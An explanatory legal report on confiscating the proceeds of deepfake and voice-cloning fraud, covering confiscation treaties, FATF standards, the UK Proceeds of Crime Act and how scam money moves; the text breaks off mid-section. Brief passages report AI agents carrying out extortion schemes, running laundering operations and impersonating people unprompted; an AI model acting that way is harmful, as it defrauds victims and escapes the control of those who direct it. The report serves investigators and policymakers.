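# Confiscating the proceeds of deepfake and voice-cloning fraud by value

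## What confiscation by value is, and which treaties and laws provide for it

Confiscation is the permanent taking of property by order of a court or other public authority, usually because the property came from crime. Some countries call it forfeiture. In value-based confiscation, a court works out how much an offender gained from a crime and orders the offender to pay that sum. The money can come from any of the offender's assets, including those unconnected to the crime. In the United Kingdom, the main statute is the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002. Under Part 2 of the Act, a court can make a value-based order, called a confiscation order, after a conviction.

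Deepfake and voice-cloning fraud is a recent form of fraud in which the offender uses AI-generated video or speech to imitate a real person, such as a relative, a finance director or a celebrity, and persuade someone to send money. The confiscation treaties and the 2002 Act contain no special rules for it, so courts apply the general rules on the profits of fraud. The stolen money can pass through several accounts within hours and may be gone by the time of a trial, while the offender still owns other property.

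### Taking the thing or taking its worth

Suppose a fraudster clones a woman's voice, phones her father and defrauds him of £10,000. The fraudster spends it all on holidays and restaurant meals. The fraudster's only remaining asset is a car worth £10,000, bought two years earlier with wages from an honest job.

Under object-based confiscation, a court can take only specific property that came from the offence or that the offender used to commit it. If a fraudster has spent £10,000 of proceeds on meals and holidays, and owns only a car that was bought with wages and not used in the fraud, the court can take nothing.

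Under value-based confiscation, the court works out how much the fraudster obtained, here £10,000, and the fraudster must pay that amount. The fraudster loses the car because they have nothing else to pay with.

The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, stresses in its project on *Confiscation under Part 2 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* that a confiscation order binds the defendant personally and does not attach to particular assets. The defendant need not sell any particular asset as long as the sum is paid, so the fraudster could borrow the £10,000 and keep the car. The amount also depends on the defendant's means. If the car were worth £6,000 and the fraudster owned nothing else, a British court would normally order payment of £6,000.

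The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, compares object-based and value-based confiscation in *Asset Recovery Guidance and Best Practices* (2025). Object-based confiscation requires a proven link between the property and the offence. Value-based confiscation requires a calculation of the criminal benefit, and the authorities can then enforce the order against property that the defendant owns or controls. Under the value-based model, the prosecutor doesn't have to trace the money from the victim's account to its present form, but does have to establish what the defendant gained and what the defendant owns now. This can be just as laborious when the assets are held in a relative's name.

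The gain can also include more than the property that changed hands. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), in its *Manual on International Cooperation for the Purposes of Confiscation* (2012), defines criminal benefit to include services and advantages as well as property, provided they form part of a person's wealth and result from involvement in an offence. For example, a court can put a price on a year's free use of a flat, even though that use cannot be seized.

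Confiscation can also be conviction-based, which requires a guilty verdict, or non-conviction-based, which does not and usually involves a lower standard of proof. British law tends to blur this distinction with the one between value-based and object-based confiscation, because its best-known value-based order requires a conviction and its best-known object-based order does not. Other systems combine them differently. Many countries, for example, take traced property as part of a criminal sentence. In extended confiscation, a court that has convicted someone of one offence also takes property that came from other crimes.

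### The Vienna Convention of 1988

Value-based confiscation entered international law through the United Nations Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances, adopted in Vienna in December 1988. In *Freezing and Confiscation of Criminal Proceeds* (2006), Kaye, then a European Commission official, calls the convention the first serious international attempt to promote the confiscation of criminal proceeds and traces its influence through most later instruments.

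The central provision is Article 5, whose text appears in a British statutory instrument, *The Extradition (Drug Trafficking) Order 1997*. It requires each state to be able to confiscate the proceeds of drug offences "or property the value of which corresponds to that of such proceeds". This would cover the car in the example if the driver had been selling drugs. States must also be able to trace and freeze such property before trial, and they may not use bank secrecy as a reason to withhold bank records.

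Article 5 also provides that if a trafficker buys a house with drug money, the house becomes liable to confiscation instead of the money. If the trafficker mixes drug money with lawful money, the mixture is liable up to the assessed value of the drug money in it. For example, if an account holds £15,000 of lawful savings and then receives £10,000 from drug sales, the authorities can take £10,000 of the £25,000 without showing which pounds came from the sales. Income from the proceeds or from the mixture is liable too.

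The rule on mixed property resembles value-based confiscation but is narrower, because it still requires a link between the crime and the account. Once the trafficker has emptied the account and spent the contents, no mixture is left, and the state can rely only on the wording about corresponding value.

The prosecution must ordinarily prove that property comes from crime. Under Article 5(7), states "may consider" reversing that burden, so that whoever holds the property must show its lawful origin, but only as far as this fits the principles of their domestic law. Kaye nevertheless thinks this may be the most significant provision in the treaty. Other paragraphs protect third parties who acted in good faith and leave each state to define the measures in its own law.

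Article 5 of the Vienna Convention covers only the proceeds of the offences in Article 3(1), which are making, selling and trafficking drugs and laundering the money from them. The convention therefore does not require states to confiscate the proceeds of voice-cloning fraud, but later instruments that reuse its wording do.

### How the same wording reached fraud

The first of these was the Council of Europe's 1990 *Convention on Laundering, Search, Seizure and Confiscation of the Proceeds from Crime*, known as the Strasbourg Convention. Article 2 requires each state to be able to confiscate "proceeds or property the value of which corresponds to such proceeds". The drafters kept the Vienna formula almost word for word but dropped the restriction to drugs. Confiscation under the treaty follows proceedings for a criminal offence, such as fraud, though states could enter reservations that narrowed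 the range of offences. All 25 states then in the European Union had ratified the convention by the time Kaye wrote.

The Warsaw Convention, a second treaty opened for signature in 2005, updated the first and left less room for reservations. According to the Council of Europe's *Interpretative Notes* (2024), states have an unconditional duty to provide for confiscation, including by equivalent value, for money laundering and for every category of offence in the treaty's Appendix, which includes fraud. For the states that have joined it, the convention is therefore the clearest treaty basis for taking a fraudster's lawful assets up to the value of the fraud.

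The Warsaw Convention also turned the Vienna Convention's suggestion about the burden of proof into a duty. For serious offences, as defined by national law, states must require offenders to show where suspect property came from, as far as the principles of their domestic law allow. States may opt out by declaration. Of the sixteen states in the Council of Europe's list of declarations, twelve, including Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden and Türkiye, refused the rule or reserved the right not to apply it. Georgia, Moldova, Romania and the United Kingdom accepted it in part or on their own terms. The British declaration describes the criminal lifestyle rules of the 2002 Act, under which a court presumes that a defendant's recent income and assets came from crime.

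In *Phillips v United Kingdom* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights rejected a defendant's argument that reversing the burden of proof breaches the presumption of innocence. Phillips had already been convicted of drug trafficking when the British court applied its statutory assumption. The assumption helped the court set the amount of the order and played no part in finding him guilty. The judges held that, with proper safeguards, this was compatible with a fair trial. Their reasoning does not extend to the question of guilt, and the Council of Europe's notes expressly state that the Warsaw rule does not oblige countries to shift the burden on that question.

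Outside Europe the main treaty is the United Nations (2000) Convention against Transnational Organized Crime, or Palermo Convention. Article 12 repeats the Vienna wording on corresponding value, on converted and mixed property, and on income. The invitation to consider shifting the burden of proof is there too. The duty is a little softer, because states must act "to the greatest extent possible within their domestic legal systems". The larger difference is in scope. Fraud comes within the Palermo Convention as "serious crime", and three conditions then apply:

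- The maximum penalty for the offence must be at least four years in prison. Fraud in England and Wales carries up to ten.
- The offence must be transnational. It is enough that people commit it in more than one state, or that they plan or direct a substantial part of it from abroad. An offence in one state with substantial effects in another also qualifies, as does one by a group that is criminally active in several.
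- An organised criminal group must be involved, meaning a structured group of three or more people who act together over a period of time for material gain.

A "structured" group needs no formal roles, and its membership can change. The definition excludes only a group that forms at random to commit an offence on the spot. A crew in which one person runs the voice software, another makes the calls and a third supplies bank accounts would very probably qualify. If the callers are in one country and the victims in another, the offence would qualify too. A lone fraudster or a couple working together would not qualify, but the treaty sets only a minimum, and a state is free to confiscate from them under its own law.

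European Union member states went further than Palermo. Kaye describes a 1998 Joint Action and a 2001 Framework Decision that together required every member state to have a system of value confiscation. In general, national courts had to be able to confiscate the proceeds of any offence with a maximum sentence of more than a year in prison, even if it involved no cross-border element or organised group. The Union has since replaced much of this law, most recently with a 2024 directive.

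The FATF standards are recommendations, not a treaty. Their force comes from mutual evaluation, in which experts from other countries assess a state's laws and results and publish their findings. According to *Boosting the FATF’s Global Asset Recovery Responses*, a paper from the London defence and security think tank RUSI, FATF noted in June 2021 that most of the countries in its latest round of evaluations had achieved only low or moderate effectiveness in confiscation, and this led it to rewrite Recommendations 4 and 38, which deal with confiscation at home and co-operation abroad.

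FATF agreed the revision in October 2023 and describes the changes as the first significant amendments on confiscation in more than three decades. Countries must now treat asset recovery as a policy priority and provide for extended confiscation as well as ordinary conviction-based confiscation. They must also allow confiscation without a conviction, so far as the fundamental principles of their law permit. This last requirement goes well beyond the earlier treaties, since the Palermo Convention does not mention non-conviction-based confiscation and the United Nations Convention against Corruption only encourages states to consider it, chiefly for offenders who have died or fled.

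The revised FATF standard defines asset recovery as the process of finding, freezing, confiscating and returning "criminal property and property of corresponding value", so the duty to act quickly also covers lawful assets that may later be needed to satisfy a confiscation order. FATF published detailed, non-binding guidance in November 2025. When it announced the guidance, more than 80% of the jurisdictions it had assessed were still at low or moderate effectiveness in asset recovery (FATF, 2025). Legal powers to confiscate by value are now common, but the evaluations suggest that using them is harder than enacting them.

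### The British line from 1986 to the 2002 Act

British confiscation law predates the Vienna Convention, although accounts often present it as the convention's product. Parliament passed the Drug Trafficking Offences Act in 1986, two years before states adopted the convention, and Britain had already been debating confiscation for some time.

Confiscation by value began with a failed attempt to use object-based powers against drug money. In *R v Cuthbertson* (1980), prosecutors tried to use an existing forfeiture power to take the profits of a group of LSD manufacturers. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the power did not cover accumulated profits. It covered only property directly related to the offence: the drugs, the apparatus for making them, the vehicles that carried them, and cash that was about to change hands or had just done so.

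The case led to a committee under Sir Derek Hodgson, a judge, which published *The Profits of Crime and their Recovery* in June 1984. The committee wanted courts to be able to confiscate proceeds whenever a convicted offender seemed to have made substantial profits, whatever the crime. The government drew on its proposals but covered only drug offences at first, in the 1986 Act. The Criminal Justice Act 1988, which became law that July, extended confiscation to other profitable offences, including fraud. The Vienna Convention followed in December, so British courts had a value-based power over the proceeds of fraud before any treaty required one.

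Treaties did influence later law, particularly on laundering and on help between states. In its declaration under the Warsaw Convention, the British government fitted its existing rules to a new treaty duty. This may be where the mistaken account comes from.

For over a decade the drug rules and the rules for other crimes ran side by side. The Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 brought them together. Part 2 contains the confiscation regime for England and Wales, and Parts 3 and 4 are the equivalents for Scotland and Northern Ireland. Under Part 2 the Crown Court proceeds in steps:

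1. It decides whether the convicted defendant has a criminal lifestyle, which depends on the type of offence or on a pattern of offending.
2. If so, it calculates the benefit from the defendant's criminal conduct in general. It must assume that what the defendant holds, and has held in the last six years, came from crime, unless the assumption turns out to be wrong or would create a serious risk of injustice.
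3. If there is no criminal lifestyle, it calculates only the benefit from the particular offences in the case.
4. It sets the sum at the amount of the benefit, or at the available amount if that is lower. The available amount is the value of what the defendant owns, plus tainted gifts (property the defendant gave away or sold cheaply after the offending began) and anything the court finds the defendant has hidden.

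The sums range from hundreds of pounds to millions. The 1988 Act had judges settle confiscation before passing sentence, but disputes over ownership badly delayed sentencing. Under the 2002 Act a judge can sentence first and postpone confiscation, ordinarily for up to two years. Amendments that took effect from 29 June 2026 changed the rules on benefit and on the available amount, among other things.

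Part 5 instead provides for civil recovery, in which an enforcement authority brings a claim about property in the High Court. The authority must show, on the balance of probabilities, that the property came from unlawful conduct or represents property that did, but it does not need a conviction. If the claim succeeds, the court makes a recovery order for that property only. Part 5 also contains quicker procedures in the magistrates' courts, such as those for cash and money in bank accounts. The fraudster with the honestly bought car would face an order for £10,000 under Part 2 but would lose nothing under Part 5.

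### Why states wanted it, and the objection about lawful property

Kaye gives two main reasons for confiscating criminal wealth of any kind. Large criminal fortunes can corrupt legitimate business and destabilise financial systems, and most organised crime exists to make a profit, so confiscating the profit removes the motive. *Confiscation* (2018), a UNODC teaching module, adds that some offenders will happily serve a prison term if they can keep the money.

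These reasons do not by themselves explain why states would take property that is not criminal. The module's further reason is that the authorities sometimes cannot locate specific assets. Another argument is fairness between offenders. If courts could take only traced property, a fraudster who saved the £10,000 would lose it, while one who spent it would lose nothing. That rule would reward offenders who spend the money quickly or launder it well.

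Critics reply that a value-based order takes things people earned honestly, such as a car bought with wages, so it looks like a fine and, on top of a prison sentence, a second punishment for one crime. The courts have not been consistent on whether confiscation is punishment. In *R v Waya* (2012), the Supreme Court said that talk of punishment "needs some qualification". The Law Commission's *Confiscation of the Proceeds of Crime After Conviction* (2020), a summary of its consultation paper, accepts that confiscation may have harsh effects but says its purpose is to remove gain, leaving punishment to the sentence. In its final report of November 2022, the Commission recommended writing that purpose into the statute. It had considered alternatives to a value-based regime, but it recommended keeping one in which the defendant pays a sum. The Home Office, responding to the report's 119 recommendations,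 promised legislation when parliamentary time allowed.

The objection is weaker where the offender really had the benefit of the money. The fraudster in the example spent £10,000 of someone else's money on holidays and meals. If the fraudster had paid for them out of wages, no wages would have been left for the car. Taking £10,000 now leaves the fraudster roughly where honest spending would have, so it does not matter that the money comes out of the car.

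The objection to confiscation by value is much stronger where the order exceeds what the offender kept. Benefit in British law means the value of what the defendant obtained, before deducting costs. A fraudster who collects £10,000 and has spent £4,000 of it on software, advertisements and callers still has a benefit of £10,000. The last £4,000 of the order then comes out of lawful property that the crime did not increase, and it is a stretch to call this removing a gain. Much of the dispute about principle is therefore about how to calculate benefit. In *Confiscation Reform*, a solicitor's assessment of the 2022 report, Binns finds the Commission's proposals sensible on procedure but less so on how courts should calculate the value of orders. The difficulty is greatest when several people carry out a fraud together, since the person whose account receives the £10,000 may pass on nearly all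 of it the same afternoon.

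## Who earns money from a deepfake or voice-cloning scam, and where it goes

A caller who uses a daughter's cloned voice to trick her father out of £10,000 rarely keeps all of it. Others may have sold the voice software, lent a bank account or turned the money into cryptoassets, and they all expect payment. Since a confiscation order depends on what each defendant obtained, investigators need to know who received which part of the money.

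### Two frauds, payment by payment

In 2024 fraudsters used a faked video call to deceive an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong, and the firm lost about US$25 million. FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, a December 2025 survey of emerging risks, describes what is evidently the same case without naming the firm or the city. The fraudsters used deepfakes of senior executives to instruct the employee to send the money to an account for a supposed project. The payment would have looked ordinary to the bank because someone with real authority at the firm had approved it. The authorities froze part of the money and were still tracing the rest when FATF published.

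FATF does not say where the rest went. In a fraud of this kind the money can pass through:

1. The receiving account. It may belong to a money mule (a person whose account receives and passes on stolen money), to a shell company or to someone who does not exist. In the jurisdiction where the video call took place, criminals have merged victims' stolen identity documents with suspects' own details and opened bank accounts under the result.
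2. More bank accounts, at home and abroad, so that each holds only part of the money and only briefly.
3. A cryptoasset exchange, where an account holder converts the money, often into a stablecoin, which is a cryptoasset pegged to a currency such as the dollar.
4. An unhosted wallet. Its owner holds the keys, so no company can block a transfer out of it, although the issuer of a stablecoin may still be able to freeze the coins.
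5. A professional laundering network, which accepts the cryptoassets and pays out cash or local currency wherever the organisers want to spend it.

Investigators in another country have traced part of this route in a case where fraudsters broadcast a deepfake news report of well-known presenters promoting shares in a fraudulent company. The victims' money went into a central account and from there into cryptoassets in unhosted wallets. The fraudsters had registered with the wallet provider under synthetic digital identities and used deepfakes to pass its checks. The provider was under foreign sanctions, the deepfake software came from a foreign supplier, and the servers were in a European country. A prosecutor in the investigators' country might need evidence from three foreign states before asking any of them to enforce an order.

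A cloned-voice call to a relative usually brings in far less, and the caller has to collect the money from someone who may never have sent a large payment. The simplest method is a bank transfer to a money mule. In the *Global State of Scams 2025 Report* (2025), an international survey by the non-profit Global Anti-Scam Alliance, 29% of victims named wire or bank transfer, more than any other channel. From the mule's account, the £10,000 can follow the same route as the US$25 million.

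Cash leaves less of a record, and some fraudsters send a courier to the victim's door to collect banknotes or gold. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts about 725 complaints of gold courier scams to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, with losses of $311.8 million. The FBI associates couriers mainly with callers who pose as technical support staff or officials, but the method would work just as well after a call in a daughter's cloned voice.

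In the United States the caller may instead send the victim to a cryptocurrency kiosk, a machine that accepts cash and sends cryptoassets to a wallet the user chooses, in this case the caller's. Losses involving kiosks reported to the FBI came to $389 million in 2025, and people aged 60 or over lost two-thirds of that. These totals cover every kind of fraud that uses kiosks, with or without AI. Jacqueline Burns Koven, who heads cyber threat intelligence at Chainalysis, a company that sells software for tracing cryptoassets, told a US Senate committee that money from American kiosks often reaches wallets associated with laundering networks in Southeast Asia (*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, 2026).

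### The separate streams of income

The largest share presumably goes to the organisers, who are the hardest to find. Sometimes the organiser is also the caller. Europol, the EU's police agency, told FATF that offenders with little skill now commit frauds with off-the-shelf AI tools. Someone who works alone with a voice-cloning app keeps whatever the mule does not take.

At the other extreme are scam centres, compounds where people work through scripts. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of people are in them, many of them trafficked and forced to commit fraud. The trafficked workers come from nearly 80 countries. The centres began in Southeast Asia, and member countries have since reported new ones in the Middle East and North Africa, Central America and West Africa. A caller who works under guard may have received nothing that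 a court could confiscate. INTERPOL (2026) noted when it launched the assessment that the people who profit stay behind intermediaries and shell companies. Organisers may also earn money from ransoms for the captives. Chainalysis traced a ransom payment for one person held in the KK Park compound in Myanmar to a wallet that also contained hundreds of millions of dollars from scams.

Launderers and money mules earn a commission or fee for moving the money. A mule might handle £10,000 and keep a few hundred. Estimates of how much professional networks handle vary widely. The US Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory Open Source Reporting on Risks Posed by Digital Assets* gives two figures for Chinese money-laundering networks, more than $16 billion in 2025 from Chainalysis and more than $100 billion from TRM Labs. The firms probably disagree about which wallets belong to a network.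 Both figures include money from other crimes, such as drug trafficking, and measure the total amount moved rather than the fees the networks earned.

Howcroft reports in *Organised crime moves billions through crypto; some stablecoins impossible to seize, freeze* that, according to FATF, a Cambodia-based financial group laundered at least $4 billion between 2021 and 2025. It used the same infrastructure for customers that included fraud gangs and North Korean hackers. An investigator who finds stolen money in such a group's wallets has to separate one customer's funds from another's.

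Sellers of cloning tools generally charge a price or a subscription, so their income does not depend on whether a particular fraud succeeds. INTERPOL describes "synthetic identity kits" on dark web markets that combine video avatars, cloned voices and biometric data, and says that ten seconds of audio is enough to make a convincing copy. Other vendors sell face-swapping software on Telegram. Some vendors accept cryptoassets, which leave a public trail, but many scammers buy their AI tools through ordinary payment channels. The seller may also be a legitimate company that offers a general-purpose voice product and does not know that a subscriber is using it for fraud.

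Vendors and gangs meet on "guarantee services", which Burns Koven describes as online marketplaces that advertise vendors and hold a buyer's payment in escrow until the vendor delivers. Vendors on the two best known, Huione and Xinbi, have offered face-altering technology, lists of potential victims, social media accounts and laundering. The marketplaces do not control the laundering, so their income presumably comes from fees on the trade. Huione's marketplace effectively closed after the US Treasury cut the group off from the American financial system, but its vendors moved to other marketplaces with little interruption.

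Advertising platforms earn money earlier, when an advertisement runs and before its victims have paid. They matter mainly in investment fraud. The FBI describes AI-generated videos of celebrities and chief executives that promote fake investment clubs, often with professional-looking endorsements on social media. The fraudsters who targeted Arup did not need an advertisement, and neither does a caller with a cloned voice. The platform's income is the price of the advertising space, which the fraudsters may have paid with money from earlier victims.

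Not all of these people and companies commit a crime by taking the money, so the table covers only who earns what and how an investigator could prove it.

| Stream | Typical form of payment | Likely location | Evidence that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | Share of the takings, in cryptoassets or through shell companies | Southeast Asia for many scam centres; increasingly elsewhere, including the victim's own country | Control of wallets and companies, internal accounts, messages about dividing the money |
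| Callers | Wages or commission; possibly nothing if trafficked | The scam centre, or the offender's home | Pay lists, scripts, call records, testimony from other workers |
| Money mules | A small cut or a flat fee | Often the victim's country | Bank statements, recruitment messages, cash withdrawals soon after a deposit |
| Professional launderers | Commission on the sum moved | Chinese-language networks in Southeast Asia; networks in South Asia | Blockchain records, agreed rates in chat messages, matching payouts in local currency |
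| Sellers of cloning tools | Price or subscription, in cryptoassets or by ordinary payment | Anywhere; often a Telegram channel or dark web shop | Sales records, customer accounts, wallet payments, support messages that reveal what the seller knew |
| Marketplaces | Fees on advertising or escrow | Online, with links to Southeast Asia | Escrow records, fee schedules, vendor listings |
| Advertising platforms | Advertising charges, usually by card or through an agency | Large companies with offices in many countries | Invoices, advertiser identity records, copies of the advertisements, earlier complaints |

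INTERPOL reports that networks in Eastern Europe have sold phishing kits (software for stealing passwords through fake websites) to scam centres in Southeast Asia, which then used networks in South Asia to launder the proceeds. The kit seller, the scam centre and the launderer can therefore each have a record of receiving the same stolen money. If a court added up what each had received, the total could exceed what the victims lost.

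### What AI changes for asset recovery

FATF's horizon scan attributes the spread of deepfakes to falling cost. A convincing fake used to require expertise and resources, but now anyone with a smartphone can make one in minutes. Romance and investment scams used to need trained staff who could keep up a conversation in the victim's language for weeks. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* argues that the cost of these staff limited how many people a gang could work on at once. AI has removed much of that limit. Each offender will probably have more victims, and each loss may be too small for the police to investigate on its own. There may also be fewer accomplices who could give evidence about where the money went.

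Synthetic identities cause a more direct problem because, even for a value-based order, the prosecutor has to prove that the defendant obtained the victim's money. If the account that received the money is in the name of an invented person, the bank's records alone will not prove that. If it is in the name of a real person, that person may be another victim. The court faces the same difficulty when it works out what the defendant owns, because a fraudster who can open accounts under false identities to receive money can also use them to store it.

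Such accounts leave other traces. FATF's warning signs include different customers sharing one device, internet addresses that don't match a customer's profile, and withdrawals immediately after deposits. Two accounts in different names on one phone are some evidence that one person controls both. Careless reuse of fakes can also help investigators. One financial institution asked a company with suspicious transactions for photographs of its premises, and the institution's software found that the backgrounds closely resembled a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer.

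FATF also expects AI to speed up laundering. In its scenarios, software agents recruit and manage straw account holders, split large sums into tiny payments across hundreds of accounts, and launder millions of dollars a month through gambling and gaming sites. Automated wallets could move assets through several countries in near real time, before a freezing request reaches any of them. FATF says several of its scenarios come from real cases but doesn't identify which. Because it presents this part of the paper as forward-looking, the scenarios are better evidence of what investigators are preparing for than of what most gangs do today.

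INTERPOL makes the stronger claim that AI agents can already plan and carry out whole fraud schemes. Its example, from a 2025 threat report by the AI company Anthropic, involves breaking into computer systems, choosing valuable data and setting a ransom. This is extortion rather than impersonation, and the example includes little detail about how the money moved afterwards.

False paperwork may hinder confiscation as much as fast transfers do. FATF describes AI-generated invoices for services nobody performed, which make transfers of stolen money look like ordinary trade. In a British criminal lifestyle case, a defendant could produce such invoices to rebut the presumption about recent income and assets. The prosecution would then have to investigate whether the invoices were genuine, for example by checking whether the supposed customer ever existed.

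Cryptoassets give criminals less of an advantage than this might suggest. Burns Koven argues that using them should put fraudsters at a disadvantage, because blockchains are public records and issuers or exchanges can often freeze the assets. One identified payment can lead investigators to hundreds of other victims. Burns Koven works for Chainalysis, which sells this kind of tracing, so she has an interest in the argument. In the deepfake share fraud, the authorities traced the money to wallets but struggled to identify their owners, which supports part of her argument. FATF has since found criminal networks developing their own stablecoins to resist freezing, which suggests that the existing ones were vulnerable to it.

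### How large the losses are, and how much involves AI

INTERPOL's assessment gives the world's losses from financial fraud in 2025 as US$442 billion. INTERPOL took the figure from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, whose research agency, Opinium, surveyed 46,000 adults online in 42 markets and asked how much they had lost to scams in the previous 12 months. For each market the calculation was:

estimated loss = share of respondents who lost money × adult population × average loss

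In the United States, 558 of 2,500 respondents had lost money, an average of $1,086.70 each. That comes to $64.8 billion when scaled up to 267 million adults. Opinium removed at least the top 2% of reported amounts to keep a few extreme answers from distorting the average.

The result covers the 42 markets, not the whole world. The American interviews ended in mid-March 2025, so most of the period they covered fell in 2024. The result includes money that victims later got back, but excludes company losses such as Arup's because Opinium interviewed individuals about their own losses. The scam types in the questionnaire range from undelivered shopping to identity theft, with no mention of AI.

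The Global Anti-Scam Alliance has since changed its method. Its *Measuring What Matters*, published in May 2026, explains that victims may forget amounts or count promised profits as losses. Respondents must now confirm larger losses, and the researchers discard any loss above a household's annual income unless the respondent can explain it. The alliance calls the new estimates more conservative, which is a reason to treat the $442 billion with some caution.

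Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimates a similar American total, $68 billion for 2025, although only 6% of its respondents had been scammed, compared with 22% of the alliance's who had lost money. The totals are similar because Gallup's victims lost much more on average.

INTERPOL's other headline figure, that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional fraud, comes from Chainalysis. According to Burns Koven's testimony, the company compared cryptocurrency scams whose wallets had visibly paid Chinese vendors of AI tools with scams whose wallets had not. The first group took in an average of $3.2 million per operation, against $719,000 for the second. Chainalysis did not subtract the cost of software, staff or laundering, so the ratio compares revenue rather than profit.

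This also doesn't show that AI caused the difference. The comparison group may contain many AI users who paid by card, and large, well-organised gangs may be more likely to buy specialist tools. Other figures in the same testimony suggest that gang size matters. Scams that bought phishing kits were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as ordinary ones, and those that bought bulk social media accounts were 238 times as effective. It is much easier to believe that big gangs buy these accounts than that the accounts multiply a gang's income by 238. The scams with AI links also received about nine times as many transfers a day, which could mean that AI lets a gang handle more victims, but a difference in size would explain it equally well.

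The FBI's report for 2025 is the first with a category for AI. It contains 22,364 complaints with AI-related information, 2% of about a million complaints, with losses of $893 million, 4% of the $20.9 billion total. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of these losses. AI-related business email compromise, in which fraudsters pose as executives or suppliers to obtain a payment, accounts for $30 million, not much more than Arup lost in one fraud. Distress scams, in which the caller imitates a relative in trouble, account for just over $5 million.

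These numbers are based on what complainants said, and a victim of a good voice clone may never learn that it was one. The FBI notes that total investment losses exceeded $8 billion and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. The gap between that total and reported AI-related losses does not establish this alone, since much investment fraud does not use AI. Victims may also blame AI for a call from a skilled human mimic. The category includes chatbot-written messages and fake profiles as well, so even a perfect count would cover more than deepfakes and cloned voices.

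Larger estimates have the same weaknesses. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion. Both this figure and the federation's overall total are about seven times the FBI's. The federation appears to have applied the same adjustment for unreported crime to everything, which assumes that victims report AI fraud as often as other fraud.

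Criminal courts could eventually provide better data, but in most fraud cases prosecutors need to prove only that the caller lied to get money, not that the voice was synthetic. One jurisdiction in FATF's scan is reviewing its criminal code to make the use of AI a distinct crime and possibly an aggravating factor in sentencing. Prosecutors there would then have a reason to establish how each fake was made, and courts would have a reason to record it.

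## Choosing between a confiscation order and seizure of traced property

To choose a legal route, prosecutors need to know whether there is a defendant whom a court can convict and whether they can trace any property to the fraud. The caller who cloned the daughter's voice may be in custody, or investigators may have only a Telegram name. The father's £10,000 may still be in a money mule's account, or it may be gone.

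In England and Wales the answers lead to these routes under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002:

| | Investigators can trace property to the fraud | Investigators cannot trace any property |
|---|---|---|
| A court can convict someone | Confiscation order for the value of the benefit; forfeiture or civil recovery of the traced property is also possible | Confiscation order, payable from whatever the defendant owns |
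| A court cannot convict anyone | Civil recovery in the High Court, or forfeiture of money, cash or cryptoassets in a magistrates' court | Usually nothing, unless prosecutors have charged someone who then absconded and left other assets behind |

Suppose £3,000 of the father's money is left in the mule's account. Forfeiture takes only that £3,000. A confiscation order against a convicted caller could be for the full £10,000. But a trial may be years away, and the mule can empty the account in minutes unless the police freeze it.

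FATF notes that authorities can pursue confiscation without a conviction alongside a prosecution or after one, so they don't always have to choose. But an enforcement authority cannot recover property under Part 5 of the 2002 Act once a court has counted it as part of a defendant's benefit in making a confiscation order. A prosecutor with both a suspect and a bank balance should therefore decide early which procedure to use for the balance.

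### Why a cloned voice needs no new offence

A confiscation order ordinarily depends on a conviction, which is possible under existing fraud law. Under section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to make a gain or cause a loss. A representation is false if it is untrue or misleading and the person making it knows that it is, or might be. A caller who pretends to be someone's daughter makes a false representation whether they clone her voice with software or imitate it themselves, and so does someone who poses as a finance director on a video call.

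The section also applies when someone submits a false representation to a system designed to receive or respond to communications, with or without human involvement. A fraudster who uses a deepfake to pass a bank's automated identity check can therefore commit the offence even if no employee sees the face.

Liability can be harder to establish when a software agent makes the calls itself. The offence requires a person who makes the representation and knows that it might be false. Someone who instructs an agent to ring pensioners in their children's voices would very probably meet both requirements. The case is less clear if the instruction was only to raise money and the agent used impersonation without being told to.

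The offence is complete when the caller tells the lie, even if the father hangs up. A failed call can therefore lead to a conviction but not to a confiscation order, because the caller has obtained nothing.

American prosecutors can use the federal wire fraud statute, which covers schemes to obtain money by false pretences over interstate or foreign communications. The statute applies however the offender produced the voice.

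### How the charge affects the order

Suppose a gang defrauds 40 people of £10,000 each, and the prosecutor charges one member with three of the frauds to keep the trial short. Unless the court finds that the defendant has a criminal lifestyle, it can count only the benefit from the offences that led to conviction and any others the defendant asks it to take into consideration. That could limit the benefit to £30,000 out of £400,000.

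A conspiracy charge can cover the whole scheme without a separate charge for each victim, but the prosecution has to prove that the defendant agreed with others to commit the frauds. It suits a gang in which one person writes the scripts, another makes the calls and a third recruits mules. Each member's benefit still depends on what that member obtained, so the charge does not make each member liable for everything.

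Money laundering is often the better charge against a mule or a professional launderer. The prosecutor must prove that the money came from crime and that the defendant knew or suspected it, but need not prove who cloned the voice. In *R v Anwoir* (2008), the Court of Appeal accepted that the prosecution can prove a criminal origin by showing either the kind of crime that produced the money or circumstances from which the only reasonable inference is that it came from crime. This helps when the fraud took place abroad and the victims are unknown.

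The charge also affects whether the court can apply the criminal lifestyle presumptions. A conviction for concealing or transferring criminal property, or for entering an arrangement to help someone else keep it, is enough by itself, but a conviction for fraud or for merely acquiring, using or possessing criminal property is not. A fraudster generally qualifies by offending repeatedly or by committing an offence over at least six months, with a benefit of at least £5,000. A single conspiracy charge may therefore fail the repeated-offending test but still qualify if the conspiracy lasted at least six months.

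*Crime and Policing Act 2026* (Beynon, 2026), a barrister's guide to the June 2026 amendments, explains that three convictions in the same proceedings, rather than four, can now show a course of criminal activity. Convictions on three sample charges can therefore lead to the wider calculation, but the court now decides whether the defendant has a criminal lifestyle only if the prosecutor asks.

### Confiscation orders, including against people who abscond

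Before the Crown Court can make a confiscation order, the prosecution must prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt. The judge then decides the remaining questions, such as how much the defendant obtained, on the balance of probabilities. If a magistrates' court convicts a money mule, the prosecutor can ask it to send the case to the Crown Court so that a judge can consider an order.

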